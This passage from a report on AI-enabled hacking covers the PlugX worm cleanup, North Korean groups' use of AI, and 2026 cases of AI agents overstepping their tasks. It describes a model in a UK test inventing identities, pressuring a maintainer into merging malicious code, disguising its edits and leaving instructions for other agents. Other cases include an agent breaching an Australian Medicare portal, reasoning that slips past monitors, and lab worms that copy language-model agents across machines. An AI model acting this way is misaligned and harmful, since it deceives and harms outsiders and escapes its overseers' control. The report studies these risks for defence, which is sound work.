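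Sekoia could have sent either to every machine that contacted its server. It held back mainly for legal reasons, since it would have been running commands on computers around the world that it did not own. It instead proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which police forces and national cybersecurity teams would decide whether to clean the networks in their own country, and Sekoia would give them the means to do it.

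This response was careful but slow. Sekoia had control of the server in September 2023, and the first American deletions came eleven months later. The delay did limited harm because no one was sending PlugX commands. If AI agents kept stealing during a similar delay, the losses would be much greater.

### The French-led clean-up

French police and the Paris prosecutor's office took charge of the operation in 2024, and France offered the solution to partner countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency, as Security Affairs reports. In a week, Sekoia built a website where officials could log in, see the infections in their country and choose which networks to clean. When a computer on a chosen network next contacted the sinkhole, the sinkhole sent the deletion command and recorded doing so. The campaign mostly used the simpler method.

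The worm had reached more than 170 countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records to find infected networks, 22 expressed interest in deleting the malware, and ten went through with it. A government commits to very little by asking for a list of victims, but it needs a legal basis to change software on its citizens' computers, and an official willing to take the blame if something breaks.

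The campaign sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 internet addresses, an average of nearly eleven each. Some addresses probably had many infected computers behind them. Others may have belonged to machines that caught the worm again from a USB drive, in which case the message count would overstate how many machines stayed clean.

### Deletion by court order in the United States

The FBI worked with the French but needed permission from an American judge. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* relies on a rule of criminal procedure that lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five federal court districts. A court in Pennsylvania could therefore authorise searches of infected machines in every state.

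When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI first asked it for its internet address. If the address was American, the server sent the self-delete command. PlugX then deleted its files and the settings that started it with Windows, wrote a short script, and shut down. The script deleted the program and then itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not let agents read or copy the contents of anyone's computer.

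By sending the command only to American machines, the FBI also avoided having to settle whether a state may clean computers abroad.

The US government had used the same power before. In April 2021, it released a request for a warrant to remove web shells, small programs that let hackers back in, from companies' Microsoft Exchange mail servers (Justice Department, 2021). Two years later, Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* requested one against Snake, a network of computers infected by Russian spies. By the time of the PlugX cleanup, American courts had an established procedure for letting the government delete malware from privately owned computers.

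The court issued the first PlugX warrant on 28 August 2024 and eight more before the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced the operation that month and said it had covered about 4,258 computers and networks.

| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacting the sinkhole each day, worldwide | 90,000 to 100,000 | Aimé and Meslay |
| Addresses that received a deletion message in the French-led campaign | 5,539 | Infosecurity Magazine |
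| American addresses that contacted the server from September 2023 | at least 45,000 | Justice Department |
| American computers and networks cleaned | about 4,258 | Justice Department |

The French-led and American totals may overlap, and one is a count of addresses while the other is a count of computers and networks. Even without overlap, they add up to only about a tenth of the addresses that contacted the sinkhole on an ordinary day.

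The owners knew nothing about this while it was happening. The FBI asked the court to delay notice until 11 January 2025, arguing that publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. Sekoia had already weakened that argument by publicly describing its takeover of the server months before the first warrant. The FBI then asked internet providers to notify their customers, most of whom would not have known that their computers had ever had the worm.

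### What the deletion could not reach

Sekoia could remove PlugX because the hackers had written the same address into every copy, left out any check on who was giving the orders, and included a command that erased the program cleanly. WannaCry also had the first two weaknesses. If PlugX had accepted only orders with a valid cryptographic signature, Sekoia could have counted the infected computers but not cleaned them.

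The self-delete command did not remove the worm from USB drives. A drive in a desk drawer can infect the next Windows computer somebody plugs it into, including one the FBI has already cleaned. The command also could not reach computers that never connect to the internet, which the worm's makers had worked hardest to infect. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable".

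Computers in countries that took no part in the cleanup stayed infected unless their owners cleaned them. Even in the United States, the FBI could clean a machine only if that machine contacted the server while a warrant was in force. In December 2024, almost four months into the operation, the FBI was still cleaning computers at a steady rate and told the court that many American machines remained infected. The last warrant expired about two weeks later.

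The operation also dealt with only one of the four command servers that researchers have linked to this family of worms. Aimé and Meslay did not know who, if anyone, still controlled the other three.

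## How much North Korean hackers already hand to AI

North Korean hackers use AI to write malware, prepare fake job offers and answer technical questions. One group has also collected the software it would need to build its own agents. In the cases researchers have described in most detail, people still choose the victims and run the operation. No public evidence shows a North Korean agent working unsupervised, let alone copying itself.

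The risk of losing control depends on how much the hackers delegate, and there are roughly four levels. In assisted work, a person asks a model for something, such as a piece of code, and decides what to do with the answer. This carries almost no risk of losing control, because nothing happens until the person acts on the answer. A supervised agent carries out many steps itself, but a person approves the important ones. An unattended agent keeps working without anyone approving its actions. A self-replicating agent also sets up working copies of itself on other machines.

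### What Kimsuky kept on its server

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published its analysis of a server used by Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Kimsuky mainly targets diplomats, academics and policy specialists. Its hackers used the server to send orders to infected computers, test malware, manage stolen data and try out AI. Genians spent months studying the server's logs.

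The hackers had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that run open-weight models on a user's own machine. They had also launched Ollama, because it had created the key files that it generates on first launch. In GPT4All they had set up a searchable store of documents, which lets the program look up relevant passages before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Genians warns that hackers could use this technique to find valuable information in large quantities of stolen files. The database shows that these hackers tried to connect documents to a model, but not which documents.

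In a folder normally used for pictures, the hackers had saved libraries for connecting programs to OpenAI's commercial models and for building agents, which are programs that can plan several steps and use tools. They had also saved transcription software and Korean-language tutorials on adding AI to programs. Genians thinks the collection strongly suggests that the group was building an AI tool for a specific purpose. That may be right, but the files are components and study material, not a working agent. Genians places the group at the stage of learning how to add existing AI to its attacks.

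The logs contained no training data or fine-tuned models, so Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained its own model. If the group built an agent from these components, it would probably have to put any stop mechanism in the software around the model, because it has shown no ability to change how a model behaves.

The group's actual use of AI was more ordinary. In 2026 it sent victims decoy documents that Genians believes it made with generative AI, partly because they had uniform layouts and emoji in their titles. Two of them, made about two weeks apart, had creation times of 5:00:04 and 5:00:44 a.m., which suggests that a program produced them on a schedule. Such a program could run with nobody present, but it would not be an agent, because it does not choose what to do next.

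The hackers also typed questions one at a time. One of them wrote a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, ran it through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. Another wrote a request to search some data for wallet passwords and Gmail details, adding "Please do not do it haphazardly." Genians could not confirm that this request reached an AI service.

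These findings all come from one company, Genians, as The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* points out. Genians also sells the detection software its analysis recommends. But the findings are specific, and the attribution does not depend on the AI tools, because the hackers repeatedly used North Korean spellings, even after correcting what they had typed.

### AI-written tools and human teams

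Another North Korean group uses AI for much of its daily work. Hutchins (2026) calls it HexagonalRodent in *Inside Lazarus*. Marcus Hutchins, who registered WannaCry's address in 2017 and now writes for the security company Expel, suspects that the group's members started out as fraudulent remote workers and turned to malware later.

HexagonalRodent targets software developers who work with cryptocurrency. Its members pose as recruiters, offer a well-paid job and send a coding test that contains malware. Just opening the test's folder in a popular code editor can start the malware, which copies passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

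AI helps at most stages. The group used it to write two new tools entirely, which Hutchins could confirm because the hackers accidentally leaked some of their prompts. They used AI design services to build websites for fake companies and gave the invented executives AI-generated portraits. Some job applicants had asked AI models to inspect the coding tests, and the models often found the malware easily. The hackers then began running the same check themselves, probably so they could write tests that would pass it.

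People still ran the operation. Hutchins found a web panel that sorted stolen wallets by team and by team member. Each team had one account, and an administrator could see all of them. The panel had no controls for moving money, so he concluded that managers used it to track their staff's performance. A configuration error briefly exposed the panel's database, which contained 31 campaign numbers grouped into six teams. If each number belonged to one person, 31 people had infected 2,726 developers' computers, an average of about 88 each.

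Managers might well want to give such repetitive work to agents, but the panel would be a poor way to supervise them. It shows wallet balances, so a manager would not notice that an agent had stopped following instructions as long as it kept earning money.

In the first three months of 2026, the group copied wallets that together held up to $12 million. It probably stole less, because hardware security devices protected many of them. Hutchins could trace money from only 13 wallets to a known North Korean address.

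OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT, mostly for questions that also have legitimate purposes, and that it had found no new capabilities. That fits Hutchins's description of the malware as unsophisticated but effective. He had earlier argued that AI would do little to make malware easier to write, because models learn mostly from well-documented techniques that security products already detect. He now partly withdraws that argument because HexagonalRodent mainly attacks individuals, and most personal computers don't run those products, so crude malware is good enough.

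Microsoft has reported that North Korean hackers use agents for reconnaissance and to manage the infrastructure behind their attacks. This is closer to delegation than asking a chatbot for code, because both jobs take many steps. But an agent can study targets or set up a server without breaking into anything, and its mistakes in that work are fairly easy to undo. The report is good evidence that North Korean hackers use agents, but it does not show that the hackers let these agents run unsupervised.

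### Why it matters where the model runs

When hackers use a commercial AI service, every request passes through a company that can refuse it, record it or close the account. After Expel contacted Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, about HexagonalRodent, Cursor blocked the user and the internet addresses involved. OpenAI said its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that it had banned several North Korean accounts before they sent any prompts.

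No company could have done this to the models on Kimsuky's server. Once the hackers have downloaded an open-weight model, they can use it without an account, and nobody else sees what they ask. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but they can try another, including one that somebody has already modified so that it doesn't refuse.

Closing an account would stop only the copies of a runaway agent that depend on that account. Somebody would have to find and clean every machine that ran a model locally.

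An ordinary computer can run only small models locally, and these are weaker than the best commercial ones. That may be why Kimsuky's hackers continued to use ChatGPT and Cursor. The Next Web describes their local models as a deliberate way of staying out of providers' sight, but the hackers did not do this consistently, since they also pasted questions about disabling antivirus software into ChatGPT.

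They also directed their malware partly through GitHub, an American company that hosts developers' code. Infected computers checked pages there every thirty minutes for new instructions. GitHub can delete those pages, but that would not free every infected computer, because the hackers also used a remote-control program that took orders from a separate server.

Local models also make the public evidence less complete. AI companies can look for North Korean users among their customers, whereas Kimsuky's experiments became known because researchers could study the logs of one server. A more autonomous experiment on a private machine could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of evidence for unattended North Korean agents is only weak evidence that none exist.

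### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is more than four times what North Korea took from Bybit in 2025. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed North Korean hackers whom the FBI calls TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). The FBI also held them responsible for the Bybit theft (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). North Korea denies involvement.

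Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, suggested that the hackers had entered through one engineer's laptop. On 3 November the exchange said instead that the intrusion had lasted five months and involved several computers (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

| Date in 2026 | What the hackers did, according to Binance |
|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team, who had downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. |
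| September | Approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. |
| 20 October | Used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises withdrawals. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. |

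The attack therefore involved AI, but the only AI Binance has confirmed was its own. A company's AI tool often has access to many internal systems, so an intruder who can give it instructions may gain some of that access. The attack shows that the hackers could exploit someone else's AI, but it isn't evidence that they had deployed an agent of their own.

Security specialists suspect, from how complex and precise recent attacks have become, that the hackers also used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, relays these views from Bloomberg and notes that nobody has confirmed them. The evidence is weak because a skilled and patient team could carry out such attacks without AI, and North Korean hackers were already stealing large sums before these tools existed.

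The laundering looked more automated. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson described the process as "on autopilot", but thought people were overseeing it and that it was probably not an AI agent. Chainalysis also saw signs of planning. Each stage started as soon as the previous one had put money in a wallet, which a fixed set of rules can do without AI.

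The people overseeing it may not have been North Korean. Michael Barnhart, who studies the country's hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If he is right, the launderers bear the risk that somebody freezes the money.

Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism that deleted their tools and traces as they went. These hackers planned how their software would disappear, whereas WannaCry's makers released a worm they could not reliably command. TraderTraitor seems to have both the skill and the motive to keep control of its tools. HexagonalRodent, which left its prompts and staff database exposed, is more likely to lose control of an agent.

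### How far other hackers have gone

Two operations by other hackers show what North Korean hackers could attempt with current tools. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each intrusion. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the accounts it had identified, which it could not have done if the hackers had used an open-weight model.

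In July 2026 an intruder at Thailand's finance ministry ran an agent without the approval prompts that coding agents often show before they execute a command. Without those prompts, the operator loses the easiest opportunity to stop a mistake. An operator can normally still shut down the program, so this is not loss of control in the strict sense. Someone may also have been watching the agent work.

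| Level of delegation | North Korean hackers | Other hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted work | Well documented, by Genians and Hutchins | Common |
| Supervised agents | Some evidence: Microsoft reports agents for reconnaissance and infrastructure | The campaign that Anthropic disclosed |
| Unattended agents | No public evidence | The Thai intrusion comes closest |
| Self-replicating agents | No public evidence | Known mainly from laboratory experiments |

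Turning a supervised agent into an unattended one takes far less work than making one that can replicate itself. An operator only has to switch off the approval prompts, so a North Korean team that already uses agents could do it in an afternoon, perhaps just because approving every command is tedious.

### Do large thefts make a mass release less likely?

The Binance theft was worth more than 500 times the most that HexagonalRodent could have taken in three months. By 3 November, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, leaving nearly $3.5 billion. Chainalysis estimates that the average loss in a suspected North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. One very large theft can raise an average a lot, but the group carried out other large thefts that year, including one of nearly $300 million from the cryptocurrency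 company KelpDAO in April.

These thefts depend on patience and secrecy. The hackers spent weeks winning the confidence of one Binance engineer, and they had already lost access to a colleague's computer when the company noticed the infection. Thousands of agents trying to break into every exchange at once would set off many more alarms, and exchanges would tighten their security, making the next big theft harder. For a group like TraderTraitor, a few supervised agents that study employees and sort stolen data would be far more useful than a mass release.

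HexagonalRodent, by contrast, earns money by infecting many people who each have a little to steal, so more attempts mean more income. Hutchins saw no sign that it tried to move between computers inside company networks, as TraderTraitor does. Its managers compare teams by the wallets they bring in, and a team leader gains nothing from protecting another group's operation targeting Binance. The success of large thefts may therefore make the leadership less interested in a mass release without changing a small team's incentives.

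The two methods also overlap, because a state that wants a few very large thefts may still search widely for a first way in. Binance says its trouble began with a tampered tool that an engineer found through a search engine, a trap that could catch anybody. A small infection can also lead to a larger one. On 9 March 2026, HexagonalRodent's malware infected a computer whose user had the same name as the developer of a code editor extension. Nine days later, researchers revealed that somebody had used that extension to spread the group's malware to other developers.

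A wide search does not require agents that copy themselves. HexagonalRodent wants the passwords on a victim's laptop, and small malware can collect them without running a language model there. The group could get most of the benefit by running agents on a few rented servers that it controls. Self-replication would become more attractive if defenders kept shutting those servers down, or if the agents could reach machines with enough computing power to run more copies.

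## Agents that exceeded their operators' instructions in 2026

Nobody has publicly documented a North Korean agent working unattended, so the best evidence of how agents behave without close supervision comes from those run by other governments and companies. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website, which Australia learned only in September. In July, an agent that a British government body was testing tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Neither operator had told its agent to do this. Both operators could still shut their agents down, and neither reported an agent copying itself to another machine, so neither case shows a lasting loss of control.

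### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

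In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. The other five models stayed within the test in all 44 of their runs.

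A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. It picked a public GitHub project unrelated to the exercise and proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used their accounts to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding assistants to run its code.

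The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

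One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them without the operator arranging it. AISI started every agent itself, so this was not self-replication. But an operator that shut down such an agent would also have to find what it had left on other people's websites.

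### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

The agents began acting outside the test on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

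AISI could act quickly because the agents ran on its own machines and it could cut off their access to the models. It was slow to notice the activity because nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. The alert came from general network security, and the activity might have continued for longer if the agent had not used Tor.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to warn the users it had contacted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody had spotted.

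### Why the agents went further than asked

AISI concludes that the agents acted as they did to complete the task. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. AISI also hadn't instructed it to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models whose developers train them to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution.

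The incident is weaker evidence of disobedience than it first appears because the agents were supposed to hack something, had an open internet connection, and in some cases thought the task was impossible by legitimate means. These conditions don't fully explain the behavior, though, because agents in other runs did the same thing when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

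The main Mythos 5 agent had also called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. In October, AISI published the results of an experiment that tested this.

### Replaying the attack

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access.

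The added information did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials that included all 16 pieces. Yet after about four additions, when researchers asked it directly, the model was more likely than not to say that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. For three of the five, this mismatch shrank or disappeared when researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, an operator can't rely on an agent's answers to predict what it will do.

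Explicitly prohibiting the attack worked much better than giving the model information. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 trials. They point out that operators usually put such limits in their direct instructions, which might be more effective than a line in the agent's notes. Nobody in this experiment ordered an agent to shut down, so it doesn't measure how often a stop order would fail. Still, a failure rate of around one in eight would be serious for agents that can copy themselves. Models that stopped attacking usually didn't undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

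Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, though the date was correct. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all leading to the conclusion that let the model carry on.

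Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they reasoned badly. They concede that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they could not see how the companies trained the models. The pattern itself is better established, and it could hide misconduct from automated monitoring. In a separate incident involving the same model, Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

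### How common the behaviour is

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
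| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low score does not always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often where it is easier. OpenAI's models became worse from one generation to the next. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

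Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other occasions on which Claude models broke into real systems. In all four, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. In one case, the agent could not reach the fictional company it was meant to attack, so it found a real website with the same name and broke into that, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). These agents had more reason than AISI's to think that their targets were fictional, so the incidents are weaker evidence that agents knowingly exceed their instructions. They do show that a small error by the operator can lead an agent to attack real systems during a test.

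### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent in the Australian case was assigned to research medical spending, a task that did not require hacking. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

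OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, deleted data or kept access to the system. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been affected. The direct harm seems to have been small, though it was reported only after a long delay.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
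|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the security hole exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

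OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past activity after its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving Australia a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day.

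Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that the delay was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

The delay created a security risk as well as a diplomatic problem. Services Australia did not know about the hole, so it could not fix it, and the hole was apparently still open when its staff confirmed it in September. Anyone else who found it in those three months could have used it. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but about nine days passed inside the Australian government after the email arrived, so the government might not have responded quickly even if OpenAI had disclosed the hole promptly.

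### What a secretive operator would lack

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all needed detailed records to work out what their agents had done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a January incident, which it found only in August. It then searched a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A covert unit has good reason not to keep such records, since investigators who gain access to a server can read them, as Genians did with Kimsuky's. But without them, the unit could have no evidence of where its agents had gone.

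North Korea would also be less likely to notice an agent exceeding its instructions. Tor traffic stood out at a government research institute, but hidden connections and false identities are normal for a hacking unit, so such an agent might look just like one doing its job. Even a company with large security teams can miss an agent's activity. A headline in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) cites sources who said OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent had spent days hacking a company.

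North Korea would presumably set different limits from AISI's. It would want its agents to deceive strangers, but might forbid them to target Chinese banks or Russian companies. The replays suggest that telling an agent a victim is Chinese might not be enough, but that an explicit ban would work most of the time. The comparison is uncertain because Järviniemi and colleagues studied hacking exercises and tested only Anthropic and OpenAI models. An open-weight model run by North Korea might be better or worse at following such a ban.

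Secrecy alone would not stop North Korea from shutting down its agents. A unit that ran them on a few rented servers could switch those servers off as quickly as AISI did, even if it had let the agents work without approval prompts, as the intruder at Thailand's finance ministry did. It could not shut them all down if they had set up copies on machines it could not reach or did not know about. None of the agents in these cases is known to have done this, and AISI saw none try to break out of its test environment.

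A secretive operator would have the most trouble dealing with damage to other people's systems. AISI could give GitHub a list of what its agent had done and ask for help undoing it. North Korea could not ask for such help, or warn a state whose systems its agents had entered, without admitting that the agents were its own. Otherwise, the victims would have to discover the intrusion themselves, and the Medicare portal's operators had not done so in the twelve weeks before OpenAI wrote to them.

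## Laboratory worms driven by language models

In two experiments published in May and June 2026, AI agents copied themselves to other machines. One team built a worm that spread through a simulated company network for a week without human help. The other had agents break into a server, copy an entire language model onto it and start it there. Both teams told their agents to spread and gave them vulnerable machines that nobody was defending. As far as anyone has reported, the agents that broke into real systems in 2026 did not copy themselves to other machines.

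### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm driven by an open-weight model from 2025. The model fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, did not retrain the model but wrote software around it that divided each attack into stages, kept notes on what the agent had found, and supplied advice suited to the target machine. Once the agent controlled a machine, it installed a copy of itself, which looked for more targets. The copies shared any passwords they found.

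The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices such as a camera and a printer. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each, such as outdated software, a default password or a badly configured service. One machine had the flaw that WannaCry exploited. In each of 15 runs, they started one agent inside the network and left it alone for seven days.

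| What the worm did | Machines per run, on average | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 73.8 percent of the machines whose weakness it had identified (23.1 divided by 31.3), although Guan and colleagues write that it exploited that share of the network. In two runs the worm reached a seventh generation, a copy seven steps removed from the original agent.

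The agents took control in 44 percent of attempts. In about two-thirds of the failures, the agent had picked the right weakness and a suitable method, but the attack code was faulty. The agents took over the machine with the flaw that WannaCry exploited in 8 of 30 attempts, and the most resistant machine in 1 of 54. The worm made up for its failures by trying again, often from a different copy. On a monitored network, some of the 53 failed attempts on the most resistant machine would probably have set off an alarm.

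The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recounts that Slammer, a 2003 worm with one fixed method, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. Five days gives defenders time to respond, though Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to shorten that time.

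### Why one patch would not stop it

WannaCry spread through one vulnerability, which a single Microsoft patch fixed. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) call the kind of code it used an "elite exploit", meaning one that works against very common software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no click from the victim. They consider such exploits the main bottleneck to building a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya. Both worms used a leaked exploit, so neither North Korea nor Russia had to develop it.

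The Toronto worm examines each machine and devises an attack for what it finds, so it does not depend on an elite exploit, and patching one flaw still leaves it other ways in. Many of the planted weaknesses were careless settings and reused passwords, which a vendor could not patch and each owner would have to find and fix.

The worm could also exploit flaws that were not in its model's training data. The researchers gave three machines flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after training had ended, and added published descriptions of them to the agents' reference library. The agents took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An operator could therefore keep such a worm up to date without retraining the model. A worm that had lost its operator would have to find new descriptions itself, which the isolated test network did not allow.

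Every machine in the test network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the general precautions of patching and dividing a network into isolated parts would still cut the worm's routes. He considers the experiment better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed.

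The worm also started inside the network, so the experiment did not test how it would spread between organisations. WannaCry could spread that way because its exploit worked on any unpatched machine it could reach over the internet. An agent that could write elite exploits would combine WannaCry's reach with the ability to adapt. In a small survey that ended in January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median cybersecurity expert said 2031 and the median forecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Mythos models have since become much better at writing exploits.

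### What stolen computing power changes

Renting a GPU that can run a small but capable model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. If the agent runs on a stolen machine, the owner pays for the hardware and electricity, and each new copy costs the operator nothing. A missed server payment could cut a North Korean unit off from its agents, but it would not stop agents running on stolen machines.

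Stolen computing power also removes the obvious places to intervene, because the Toronto worm is designed to work without an account with an AI company or a rented server. When it takes over a machine with a powerful GPU, it installs the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their questions to that model, and switch to another GPU machine if the first goes offline.

The seven-day runs tested only part of this design. The team had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous networks, so all the copies used a shared pool of models outside the test networks. The copies' requests travelled back from copy to copy until they reached the machine where the worm had started. Switching off that machine would have left every copy in the network without a model.

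The researchers tested the missing step separately, giving the agent the administrator passwords in advance. In 69 percent of 32 attempts, it installed the model on the new machine and started a copy of itself that used that model. When the copy did not need its own model, the agent succeeded 94 percent of the time. The individual parts work, but nobody has publicly shown a worm that kept itself running for a week on GPUs it had taken over.

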